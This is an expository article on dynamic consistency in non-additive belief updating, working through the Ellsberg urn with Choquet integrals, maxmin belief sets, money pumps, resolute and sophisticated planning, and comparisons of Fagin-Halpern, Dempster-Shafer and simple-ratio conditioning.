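# Dynamic Consistency of Non-Additive Belief Updating in Learning Agents

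## Non-additive beliefs and what consistency over time means

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best in advance is still the plan it judges best when the time comes to carry it out. An agent that holds ordinary probabilities, maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule always has this property. An agent with non-additive beliefs weighs events with numbers that don't add up the way probabilities do, or uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. After learning something, even something it had fully allowed for, it may prefer a different plan from the one it chose in advance.

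Economists and statisticians developed these forms of belief for decision-makers who know too little to assign a probability, a condition they call ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it in 1921 from ordinary risk, where the decision-maker knows the odds. AI researchers have since given the same beliefs to learning agents, which can have the same trouble keeping to their plans.

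### An urn that no probability fits

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and the agent makes two separate choices. The first is between a bet on red and a bet on black, and the second is between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
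|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people take red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they choose the odds they know, first one third over something between zero and two thirds, then two thirds over something between one third and one.

Suppose the agent made these choices using a probability p. Choosing red over black means p(red) > p(black). Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow). Subtracting p(yellow) from both sides gives p(black) > p(red), which contradicts the first inequality. Since every bet pays either $100 or nothing, no assumption about how the agent values money can remove the contradiction.

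Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used problems of this kind to challenge the axioms of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage had published in 1954. Under the sure-thing principle, the axiom at issue, if two bets pay the same amount on some event, that amount should not affect which bet the agent prefers. In the urn problem, the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, and the pairs differ only in whether yellow pays nothing or $100. Ellsberg held that many reasonable people violate the axioms in such problems and don't want to obey them. Savage himself violated them when faced with such bets, and he stood by his choices.

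One can still call the choices a mistake. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, grants that expected utility is beyond reproach as a standard, and considers helping people correct their "biases" so that their choices conform to it. But people may feel strongly about their judgements, and in that case the theory of belief has to change.

### Capacities and the Choquet integral

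A capacity v gives each event a weight from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and a larger event never gets less than a smaller one inside it. Nothing requires the weights of separate events to add up. For the urn, a cautious agent can give each event the lowest probability that its information allows:

- v(red) = 1/3
- v(black) = v(yellow) = 0
- v(red or black) = v(red or yellow) = 1/3
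- v(black or yellow) = 2/3

Black and yellow each have a weight of zero, but the event "black or yellow" has a weight of two thirds. These are the most cautious weights consistent with what is known about the urn. The usual choices require much less. As Jaffray notes, they require only that red have more weight than black, and that "black or yellow" have more weight than "red or yellow".

To value a bet with a capacity, Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, used the Choquet integral, which takes its name from the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Write the payoffs in rising order, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, on the events E₁, …, Eₙ, and read them as utilities. Then

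V = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·v(E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·v(Eₙ).

The agent starts with the payoff it is sure of, then adds each further increase in payoff multiplied by the weight of the event that pays at least that much. With an additive v, this is ordinary expected value. For the urn, the four bets in the table have values of 33⅓, 0, 33⅓ and 66⅔, so the agent makes the usual choices.

A bet with three different payoffs shows more of the machinery. Let yellow pay 30, red 60 and black 120. The agent is sure of 30. The step from 30 to 60 needs red or black, with weight 1/3, and the step from 60 to 120 needs black, with weight 0:

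V = 30 + 30 × 1/3 + 60 × 0 = 40.

The same sum can be regrouped as 60 × 1/3 + 120 × 0 + 30 × 2/3, so for this bet the agent behaves as if the urn held no black balls. If the payoffs on black and yellow are swapped, the value is again 40, but the agent behaves as if the urn held no yellow balls. Dominiak and Lefort (2009), in *Unambiguous Events and Dynamic Choquet Preferences*, present capacities in this way. Each ranking of the outcomes has its own probability distribution, and bets that rank the outcomes differently may use different distributions.

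Mixing the two bets shows the oddity. A bet that pays their average on each colour yields 60 on red and 75 on either black or yellow. Its value is 60 + 15 × 2/3 = 70, although each original bet was worth 40. The mixture is a hedge, because the unknown proportion of black to yellow no longer matters, and an agent that dislikes ambiguity will pay for that.

### Belief sets and the maxmin rule

Another way to describe the same agent is to give it a belief set, a closed convex set C of probability distributions that it considers possible. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. Some authors call this a credal set. Under the maxmin rule, the agent calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in C and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

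Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived the rule from axioms on preferences. The two distinctive axioms are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Under uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, as with the hedge above. Under certainty-independence, mixing two bets with the same constant payoff does not change their ranking. The classical independence axiom extends this to mixing with any bet, and so rules out any preference for hedging.

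For the urn, C contains every distribution with probability 1/3 on red, λ on black and 2/3 − λ on yellow, where λ runs from 0 to 2/3. The three-payoff bet has expected value

60/3 + 120λ + 30(2/3 − λ) = 40 + 90λ,

which is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals 40. The Choquet integral gave the same figure, and the agreement is no accident. A capacity is convex if v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The urn's capacity passes; for "red or black" and "red or yellow", for instance, the left side is 1 + 1/3 and the right side 2/3. The core of a capacity is the set of distributions that give every event at least its weight under v. In the urn, red must get at least 1/3 and "black or yellow" at least 2/3, which fixes red at exactly 1/3 and leaves λ free, so the core is C. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012), in *When is Ambiguity-Attitude Constant?*, state the general result, which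 is Schmeidler's: for a convex capacity, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over the core. The integral loads as much probability as v permits onto the worst outcomes, and convexity guarantees that the resulting distribution lies in the core.

Gilboa and Schmeidler warn that a belief set and the capacity it generates can value the same bet differently, because the set may be smaller than the capacity's core. Suppose an agent leaves open two distributions over red, black and yellow, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), along with their mixtures. A bet paying 100 on red, 50 on yellow and nothing on black has expected values of 45 and 40 under the two distributions, so the maxmin rule gives 40. The Choquet integral uses only the lowest probability of each event and gives 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.2 = 35, because those lowest probabilities leave out the fact that the probabilities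 of red and black rise together.

Maxmin is also an extreme attitude toward ambiguity. Eichberger and colleagues point to experiments in which people sometimes seek ambiguity, and they study a broader rule that takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility. Maxmin is the special case that puts all the weight on the lowest.

Such beliefs are useful to a machine because the usual theory of learning assumes that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, and a learner whose surroundings are more complex than itself cannot count on that. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay introducing one family of such agents, gives the example of a learner that assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from independent tosses of a biased coin, when the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each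 long run, the learner gives probability close to 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, which then does not appear at all in the next run, and more data does not correct the error. Other agents make the problem worse. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that learns well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent it had ruled out. A hypothesis in the form of a belief set can describe the part of the environment that the learner is able to model and leave the rest open. The learner then aims for the best worst case, with guarantees that hold even though none of its individual models is true. A reader of the essay objected that a learner can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart without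 being able to compute either. The reply was that such cases are contrived, which seems right for anything as large as the real world.

### Learning something, and two demands on what follows

Suppose the agent now learns that an event A has occurred. The most direct way to revise a belief set is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set that gives A a positive probability and keeps all the results. The agent then applies the maxmin rule to the new set. Other rules discard some of the distributions, and capacities have their own conditioning formulas.

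Two principles say how choices before and after the news should hang together. An act is a function that assigns a payoff to each state of the world. Write f ≽ g if the agent likes act f at least as much as act g beforehand, f ≽_A g if it does so after learning A, and f ~_A g if it is then indifferent. In the version that Dominiak and Lefort use, for every event A with positive weight:

- **Consequentialism:** if f and g pay the same in every state inside A, then f ~_A g.
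- **Dynamic consistency:** if f and g pay the same in every state outside A, then f ≽ g exactly when f ≽_A g.

Under consequentialism, the agent ignores what it would have won had A not occurred. Dynamic consistency requires that if two acts differ only when A occurs, the agent's preference between them stays the same after it learns that A has occurred, because choosing between them beforehand is already choosing for the case of A. Most of the literature takes this formulation for granted, but Hill (2020) argues that it misstates dynamic consistency and that a better statement removes the conflict with ambiguity.

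An expected-utility agent that uses Bayes' rule satisfies both. Its conditional distribution p(·|A) puts no probability outside A, so payoffs there cannot count, and that is consequentialism. For dynamic consistency, let f and g agree outside A. The terms outside A cancel, and

E[u(f)] − E[u(g)] = Σ p(ω)·[u(f(ω)) − u(g(ω))], summed over the states ω in A,

= p(A) · (E[u(f) | A] − E[u(g) | A]).

Since p(A) is positive, the differences before and after the news have the same sign. The proof assumes that the utility function u stays the same; Siniscalchi (2011) likewise assumes that the agent's attitude to risk does not change.

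Jaffray explains that an agent that satisfies both principles can solve a long decision problem backwards, finding the best choice at each final step and working towards the start, and never has reason to pay to avoid information. He constructs a decision tree on the urn in which an agent values each stage by a Choquet integral and correctly foresees its own later choices. That agent ends up with a plan that pays a little less than another available plan, whichever ball is drawn.

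The cancelling step fails for the maxmin rule because a lowest expected value is not a sum over states with fixed weights. The worst distribution depends on the whole act, including the payoffs outside A. No other updating rule can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in general. Suppose f and g agree outside A, and let f′ and g′ be the same acts with a different common payoff outside A. By dynamic consistency, f ≽ g exactly when f ≽_A g. By consequentialism, f ~_A f′ and g ~_A g′, so f ≽_A g exactly when f′ ≽_A g′. By dynamic consistency again, f′ ≽_A g′ exactly when f′ ≽ g′. The common payoff therefore never affects the preference between the two acts. This is the sure-thing principle, which the usual choices on the urn violate.

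So an agent that satisfies both principles on every event, along with the other standard axioms, must hold ordinary probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule. Ghirardato (2002) formally proved this for subjective beliefs in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, and Dominiak and Lefort call the result "folk wisdom" in decision theory.

Dynamic consistency is still possible if it is not required "on every event". Dominiak and Lefort show that a Choquet agent that obeys consequentialism can stay dynamically consistent for a fixed sequence of announcements if the events announced are unambiguous. They call an event A unambiguous if v(B) = v(B ∩ A) + v(B ∩ not-A) for every event B. Red is unambiguous, so announcing whether the ball is red preserves consistency. Yellow is not, because "black or yellow" has weight 2/3 while black and yellow each have weight 0, and announcing that the ball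 is not yellow is enough to make the agent prefer to deviate from its plan.

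## An urn, a partial announcement and a reversed plan

The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, and a winning bet now pays 1. Someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and gets 1 for a correct guess. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it can decide in advance what to do if it hears "not yellow".

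Yellow pays either way, so planning to bet on red is equivalent to a bet on "red or yellow", and planning to bet on black is equivalent to a bet on "black or yellow". The unknown probability of black, λ, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

- Planning red has an expected value of 1/3 + (2/3 − λ) = 1 − λ. This is lowest at λ = 2/3, where it equals 1/3.
- Planning black has an expected value of λ + (2/3 − λ) = 2/3, whatever λ is.

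An agent that follows the maxmin rule therefore plans black. Suppose it then hears "not yellow" and updates prior by prior. For a given λ, the probability of "not yellow" was 1/3 + λ, so Bayes' rule gives

p(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + λ) and p(black | not yellow) = λ / (1/3 + λ).

As λ goes from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. At worst, a bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. The agent drops its plan and bets on red, although it had allowed for everything it has heard.

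Black looked good in advance because the plan also wins on yellow, and an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. Of the plan's 2/3, λ comes from the case where the ball is not yellow and 2/3 − λ from the case where it is. Once the agent has heard "not yellow", the second part is the plan's off-branch value, meaning the expected value the plan would have earned had the evidence been different. Prior-by-prior updating leaves it out, and what remains can be as low as zero. This form of updating also counts the distribution with λ = 0, under which black cannot win, as much as any other, even though that distribution made "not yellow" least likely, with a probability of 1/3 compared with 1 at λ = 2/3.

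Whether the agent keeps to its plan depends on how much yellow pays. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) compares a case where yellow pays 1 with a case where it pays nothing. If yellow pays some amount x between 0 and 1, planning red is worth 1/3 and planning black is worth 2x/3, so the agent plans black only if x is above 1/2. After learning "not yellow", it bets on red whatever x is, so it reverses its plan if x is above 1/2.

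### The money pump

Suppose the agent owns a ticket for "red or yellow", which it values at 1/3. Before the announcement, a dealer offers, for a fee, to exchange it for a ticket on "black or yellow". The agent values the new ticket at 2/3, so it will pay up to 1/3. If the announcement is "not yellow", the dealer offers to change the ticket back for another fee. The new ticket can now win only on black, which the agent values at 0, and the old ticket can win only on red, which the agent values at 1/3, so the agent will again pay up to 1/3. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1 and the dealer makes no further offer.

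With a fee of 0.1 for each exchange, the agent ends up as follows.

| Ball drawn | If it had kept its ticket | After dealing |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.8 |
| Black | 0 | −0.2 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent is worse off whichever ball is drawn. The dealer takes no risk and needs no information about the urn, because the tickets cancel, leaving only the fees. With fees just under 1/3, the agent loses almost 2/3 whenever the ball is red or black.

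Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, reach the same result without a dealer. Their agent could have "red or yellow" for free, but it pays a small sum for the chance to follow the "black or yellow" plan instead. When the time comes it bets on red, so it has paid for "red or yellow" after all. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, defend a related principle for an agent that does not yet know which of two sources produced a signal. Their argument uses a bookmaker who makes a swap and then reverses it. Their bookmaker trades back whichever source it turns out to be, while on the urn it is enough to trade back after "not yellow".

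The dealer can use this money pump only once per announcement. The agent's preferences are orderly both before and after the news, so the dealer can't keep trading the same tickets in a cycle and has to wait for a new urn. The dealer also needs an agent that doesn't anticipate the second trade.

### Naive, resolute and sophisticated agents

An agent that makes both trades is naive. At each point it picks the plan that looks best and assumes it will carry that plan out.

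A resolute agent makes the first trade and refuses the second, because it sticks to the plan it judged best in advance. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy in 1990 as "resolute choice". The economist Mark Machina had argued in 1989 that agents who violate expected utility should not be consequentialists. In a passage that Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote, he described consequentialism as "snipping" the decision tree at the current choice and throwing the rest away. A resolute agent still considers what yellow would have paid, even after the announcement has ruled yellow out.

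A sophisticated agent predicts that it will bet on red after "not yellow", and considers only plans that fit this prediction. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this policy in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. He wrote that they should choose "the best plan among those that [they] will actually follow". The policy is called consistent planning, and Siniscalchi extends it to ambiguity. A sophisticated agent declines the dealer's first trade because it sees that the first will lead to the second.

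| Agent | Trades made | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Both | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Sophisticated | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Resolute | The first only | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |

The resolute policy is the best of these by the agent's own initial standard, but it is hard to carry out. If the agent updates prior by prior, it has to bet on black when it values that bet at 0 and the alternative at 1/3. Some theorists remove this conflict by letting the plan influence the updating, so that the agent discards any distributions that would lead it to abandon the plan.

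Siniscalchi adds a safe option that the agent must accept or decline before the announcement. The option pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black, and the usual amount if it is yellow. When yellow pays 1, the safe option has a lowest expected value of 1/2, between the 2/3 for planning black and the 1/3 for planning red. A sophisticated agent accepts it, because it foresees that it would not follow through on a plan to bet on black. When yellow pays nothing, the safe option's lowest expected value is only 1/6, and the agent does better to wait and bet on red.

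Sophisticated and naive agents differ in what they expect themselves to do, and Siniscalchi shows that this difference can be observed before the announcement in their choices between whole decision problems. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent is offered three problems. After "not yellow", it must bet on red in the first, must bet on black in the second, and is free to choose in the third. A sophisticated agent prefers the second problem and is indifferent between the other two, because it expects to bet on red if it is free to choose. Earlier writers had treated consistent planning as a game between successive selves of one person, but Siniscalchi needs only the preferences that a single agent holds at the start.

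### Paying not to hear the announcement

A sophisticated agent may also pay to stay ignorant. Suppose it can choose its bet before or after the announcement, with yellow paying 1 in either case. If it chooses before, it takes black, which is worth 2/3. If it waits, it will bet on red, which it now values at 1/3. So it will pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow before it bets. It will pay the same amount to anyone who can commit it to black.

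Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who prefers not to look at all the data ought to be embarrassed. They find the preference especially strange here because the usual reason for modelling ambiguity is that people lack reliable information, and such people would presumably want more. The problem is not limited to maxmin agents. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite Peter Wakker's 1988 argument that aversion to information is typical of theories that depart from expected utility.

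In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to them, Siniscalchi points out that an agent that waits gains information but loses the ability to commit to a plan. If it could commit to any plan, it could commit to one that ignores the announcement, so the information could never do harm. In this problem the information is worthless even to an agent that can commit, because the same two bets, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", are available with or without it. The agent therefore pays the whole 1/3 for commitment.

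He then changes the bets so that information has value. The agent now chooses between a ticket on "red or yellow" and a ticket on black alone. If it must choose before the announcement, its best choice is "red or yellow", worth 1/3. If it can commit to a plan before hearing the announcement, it can plan to take the black ticket after "not yellow" and the "red or yellow" ticket after "yellow". That plan wins on black and on yellow, so it is worth 2/3, and the announcement adds 1/3. If the agent can't commit, it will take "red or yellow" after either announcement, which is again worth 1/3. The loss from being unable to commit exactly cancels the gain from the information. In another example, with four states, the loss cancels only part of the gain.

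The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't make the payment harmless. An agent that pays 0.1 to bet on black without hearing the announcement ends with −0.1 on red and 0.9 on black or yellow. If it had listened for free and bet on black anyway, it would have ended with 0 on red and 1 on black or yellow. A plan formally available to the agent would therefore have done better whichever ball was drawn, much as in Jaffray's decision tree. The only defence of the payment is that the agent would not have carried out the better plan.

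### Why another conditioning rule does not help

Any updating rule under which the agent considers only what can still happen, not just prior-by-prior updating, leads to at least one reversal. Let "red₀" stand for the plan to bet on red when yellow pays 0 and "red₁" for the same plan when yellow pays 1, with "black₀" and "black₁" defined likewise.

1. The usual choices on the urn are red₀ over black₀ and black₁ over red₁.
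2. By dynamic consistency, the agent has the same two preferences after hearing "not yellow".
3. By consequentialism, what yellow would have paid no longer matters, so the agent is then indifferent between red₀ and red₁, and between black₀ and black₁.
4. The agent therefore strictly prefers red to black and black to red, which is impossible.

An agent that updates prior by prior bets on red, so it reverses its plan when yellow pays 1. An agent whose rule leads it to bet on black reverses its plan when yellow pays 0. Dominiak and Lefort note that an agent could also reverse both plans, which would violate both principles.

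These are the steps from the two principles to Savage's sure-thing principle, applied to the urn. The sure-thing principle also implies the two principles. Savage defined an agent as preferring f to g after an event E if, beforehand, it prefers f to g when both have the same payoff outside E. This definition makes sense only if the preference is the same whatever that payoff is, which Siniscalchi observes is exactly what the sure-thing principle guarantees.

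Bayes' rule then follows for any agent that maximises expected utility before and after the news. Noor and Yang set out the proof. If two acts agree outside E, the terms outside E cancel as before, so the agent ranks the acts by their utilities in E, weighted by the prior probabilities of those states. Dynamic consistency requires the same ranking after the news. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the prior probabilities conditional on E. Only one probability distribution fits an expected-utility ranking, so these must be the agent's new beliefs.

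Economists have proved versions of the conflict from different starting points.

- Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically consistent beliefs must be Bayesian*, keep all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle and add dynamic consistency. The agent must then have a single probability distribution and revise it by Bayes' rule. They do not assume consequentialism in full. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that the updated beliefs may depend on what an act would have paid outside the event.
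- Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) start from an agent that values acts by a Choquet integral. If it satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency, its capacity must be additive, so it has ordinary probabilities after all.
- Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, spell out what Ghirardato's theorem means for a Choquet agent. Suppose that it satisfies both principles, and that news about the state never changes its ranking of sure outcomes. Then its utility function stays the same, its capacity is additive, and it updates by Bayes' rule.

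A resolute agent is not a counterexample to Epstein and Le Breton's theorem, because it gives up more than consequentialism to keep dynamic consistency. In the urn example, it also violates another of Savage's axioms, which requires that the size of the prizes not affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on. Suppose yellow pays 1. If a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one 0, planning black is worth 2/3 and planning red 1/3. If a correct guess pays 3 and a wrong one 2, planning red is worth 5/3 and planning black 4/3. After "not yellow", an agent that sticks to its plans will therefore bet on black for the small prizes and on red for the large ones, so it has no settled view about which colour is more likely.

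Prior-by-prior updating does preserve a weaker kind of consistency. After "not yellow", the agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a sure 1/3. If the bet pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow, its lowest expected value before the announcement is also 1/3, so the agent was indifferent then too. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains that the preferences before and after agree in this way whenever the payoff outside the event equals the value of the bet given the event, and that Pacheco Pires used this property in 2002 to characterise prior-by-prior updating. With other payoffs, the agreement can fail. If yellow pays 1, the agent would give up its bet on black for nothing after "not yellow", although giving it up in advance would cut the plan's value from 2/3 to 0.

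The plan reversal doesn't require unknown odds either. In the Allais paradox, people's choices between lotteries with known odds depend on a prize that the lotteries have in common. Siniscalchi models this with an agent that knows the odds but gives them distorted weights. This agent reverses its plan in the same way.

### Whether the reversal is irrational

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), the final version of their critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the usual choices on the urn are a mistake. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the agent does not regret it after seeing it analysed, without any new facts. People who judge "A and B" to be more likely than "A" fail the test, because they are embarrassed when someone explains the error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect an agent that prefers known odds to fail it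 too, once it sees that over time this preference leads it to pay and get nothing in return if it is naive, or to avoid information if it is sophisticated.

They use a different example against resolute agents. Yellow pays nothing unless the agent spends a sum S at the start, in which case yellow pays 1. If the agent doesn't spend the money, its best plan is to bet on red, worth 1/3. If it does, its best plan is to bet on black, worth 2/3 − S. So it spends the money when S is 0.3 and declines when S is 0.35. After the announcement "not yellow", the agent that spent the money still bets on black and the agent that declined still bets on red, although they have the same information about the ball and the same choice of bets. They differ only in money already spent, a sunk cost that standard economics treats as irrelevant to the choice.

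Siniscalchi answers that the cost is a distraction. Even with S set to zero, the agent would still bet on black where yellow would have paid 1 and on red where yellow would have paid nothing. Giving up consequentialism means letting these unrealised payoffs count. That is correct, but it hardly makes the behaviour less odd, and Siniscalchi has misgivings of his own. Suppose the agent knows that at most 30 of the balls are black. If yellow pays 1, betting on black is among its best plans, and one way to keep it content with that plan after "not yellow" is to discard every distribution except the one that gives all three colours equal probability. If yellow pays nothing, it plans to bet on red and can keep every distribution. After the announcement, the agent therefore has exact odds in one problem and a range of odds in the other, although its information is the same in both and Ellsberg took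 ambiguity to depend on the information a person has.

The two sides also disagree about commitment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people limit their own options against an opponent in a game, or throw away their cigarettes, because nobody can reason away an opponent or a craving. But they argue that an agent makes up its belief set to help it think, so it can change the set if the set leads it to fear its own future choices. Siniscalchi replies that the agent has already had its chance to do so. In his view, a theorist should let the agent reconsider for as long as it likes and study the preferences that remain. If it still wants to plan black and then bet on red, a theorist who calls this embarrassing is only expressing a personal taste. He does rule out naive choice, because he holds that rational preferences must be transitive and must not lead to options that are worse in every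 state.

Apart from those two exclusions, any preference passes Siniscalchi's version of the test if the agent is stubborn enough. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein have only a guess about how agents would feel after reflection, and Savage, who knew the argument for his axioms better than anyone, stood by the choices that broke them. Siniscalchi does show that the critics are not arguing from a neutral position. A theorist can have any two of full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency, but not all three. Insisting on the last two therefore excludes ambiguity aversion before the argument starts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein insist on them because, to them, a belief changes only in response to facts and does not contradict the plans already built on it.

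They still have to explain why so many people prefer the known odds. They argue that it is sensible to be wary of unknown odds in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person taking it or can influence the odds. In their view, people carry this habit into the laboratory, where nobody is manipulating the urn. Siniscalchi doubts that subjects of different ages and countries all misapply the same habit, and mentions experiments that tried to control for it. He ends by asking for evidence on how people behave when choices unfold over time. Dominiak, Lefort and a colleague had by then run an experiment on this urn.

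Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, rejects both sides' assumption that the agent expects exactly the announcement the theorist has in mind. Suppose the agent thinks it may hear whether the ball is yellow or may hear nothing. A plan to bet on black then covers two cases, betting after hearing "not yellow" and betting after hearing nothing. The agent may prefer red in the first case and black in the second. Its advance preference for black agrees with its preference in the second case, and Hill counts this as consistent. On his account, an agent turns down information only when accepting it would spoil other information it expected to receive, which means the information was not free.

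This works well for an investor who has no idea what a company will disclose, but less well for the urn, where the agent knows the rules. Hill replies that if the agent is certain it will hear whether the ball is yellow and nothing else, then dynamic consistency, properly stated, restricts the beliefs it can hold in advance, and the permitted belief sets do not produce the usual choices. An agent that makes those choices must therefore expect something else. But telling the agent when it will hear about yellow gives it no evidence about how many of the sixty balls are black, so it is hard to see why its beliefs about the urn should depend on that timing.

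## Conditioning rules compared on the urn

In the urn problem, the agent plans to bet on red when yellow pays nothing and on black when yellow pays 1. If it later ignores what yellow would have paid, it must break at least one of these plans. The conditioning rule determines which plan it breaks and what it then believes about the sixty unknown balls.

For an ordinary probability p, Bayes' rule divides p(A ∩ E) by p(E). There are several ways to write that fraction, because p(E) equals 1 − p(E′), where E′ is the complement of E. For a capacity v, the different ways give different numbers. Three are common:

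- Fagin-Halpern, the capacity version of prior-by-prior updating: v(A ∩ E) / [v(A ∩ E) + 1 − v(A ∪ E′)]
- Dempster-Shafer: [v((A ∩ E) ∪ E′) − v(E′)] / [1 − v(E′)]
- Simple ratio: v(A ∩ E) / v(E)

In *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Asano and Kojima (2018) call the simple ratio "naive Bayes" and note that all three formulas reduce to Bayes' rule when v is additive.

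On the urn, E is "not yellow" and E′ is "yellow". The cautious capacity gives weight 1/3 to each of red, "red or black" and "red or yellow"; 2/3 to "black or yellow"; and 0 to black alone and to yellow alone.

| Rule | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Fagin-Halpern | (1/3) / (1/3 + 1 − 1/3) = 1/3 | 0 / (0 + 1 − 2/3) = 0 |
| Dempster-Shafer | (1/3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1/3 | (2/3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 2/3 |
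| Simple ratio | (1/3) / (1/3) = 1 | 0 / (1/3) = 0 |

### What the agent now believes about the urn

Prior-by-prior updating keeps every value of λ, the unknown probability of black. Its weight of 1/3 for red comes from an urn with sixty black balls, and its weight of 0 for black comes from an urn with none. The weights don't add up to one because they come from different urns.

The Dempster-Shafer rule keeps only λ = 2/3, the urn with sixty black balls and no yellow ones, because it gives "not yellow" probability 1, whereas the simple ratio keeps only λ = 0, the urn with sixty yellow balls, where that probability is just 1/3. More generally, for any convex capacity, v(E) is the lowest probability that any distribution in the core gives to E, and the simple ratio updates exactly the distributions that reach this minimum. The simple ratio therefore selects distributions by minimum likelihood,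 which is hard to defend as a way of learning, even though the rule looks the most like Bayes' rule.

The Dempster-Shafer rule shifts the agent's beliefs in the right direction, but much too far. A draw that isn't yellow is only three times as likely from the urn with sixty black balls as from the urn with none, yet after one such draw the agent is certain that the urn holds no yellow balls, and its range of probabilities has become exact. A Bayesian who started with a uniform distribution over λ would give black a probability of 1/2 after the same draw.

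With a capacity that is not convex, the two rules can leave some ambiguity. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2010), in *Comparing three ways to update Choquet beliefs*, studied neo-additive capacities, which describe an agent that partly trusts a single distribution π and puts the rest of its weight on the best and worst outcomes. For every event except the impossible and the certain one, v(A) = δo + (1 − δ)π(A), where δ measures distrust of π and o is the share of δ placed on the best outcome. Suppose π gives each colour 1/3, with δ = 0.2 and o = 0.5. After the agent learns "not yellow", red and black each get 0.5 under Fagin-Halpern, 0.42 under Dempster-Shafer and 0.58 under the simple ratio. Dempster-Shafer updating removes all the agent's optimism, and the simple ratio removes all its pessimism. Eichberger and colleagues found that only the Fagin-Halpern rule preserves the original balance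 between optimism and pessimism.

### Which plan survives

After "not yellow", the agent bets on the colour with the larger weight.

| Rule | Bet | Keeps the plan when yellow pays 0 (red) | Keeps the plan when yellow pays 1 (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagin-Halpern | Red | Yes | No |
| Dempster-Shafer | Black | No | Yes |
| Simple ratio | Red | Yes | No |

Under each of two rules, the ranking of red and black is the same for every capacity that produces the usual choices. The simple ratio divides v(red) and v(black) by the same number, so red still ranks above black. The Dempster-Shafer rule subtracts v(yellow) from both v(red or yellow) and v(black or yellow), then divides both results by the same number, so black ranks above red.

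Asano and Kojima point out that the Fagin-Halpern rule can lead the agent to break either plan. Suppose the agent also knows that at least 25 of the sixty balls are black and at least 10 are yellow, so there are between 25 and 50 black balls. It still makes the usual choices, preferring a bet on red (worth 30/90) to one on black (25/90), and "black or yellow" (60/90) to "red or yellow" (40/90). After it learns "not yellow", red is worth at least 30/80, or 0.375, and black at least 25/55, or about 0.455. The agent now bets on black, which fits its earlier choice of "black or yellow" but breaks its plan to bet on red. On the original urn, it would have kept the plan to bet on red and broken the other.

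### An imagined payoff outside the event

All three formulas come from one calculation comparing two bets. For an event A inside E, the first bet pays 1 if A occurs, 0 if E occurs without A, and some amount h if E does not occur. The second pays a fixed amount m if E occurs and h if it does not. The value of m that makes the agent indifferent between the bets before learning whether E occurs is a natural candidate for the weight of A given E.

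- If h = 1, the bet is worth v(A ∪ E′) and its replacement is worth m + (1 − m)·v(E′). Solving for m gives the Dempster-Shafer formula.
- If h = 0, the bet is worth v(A) and its replacement m·v(E). This gives the simple ratio.
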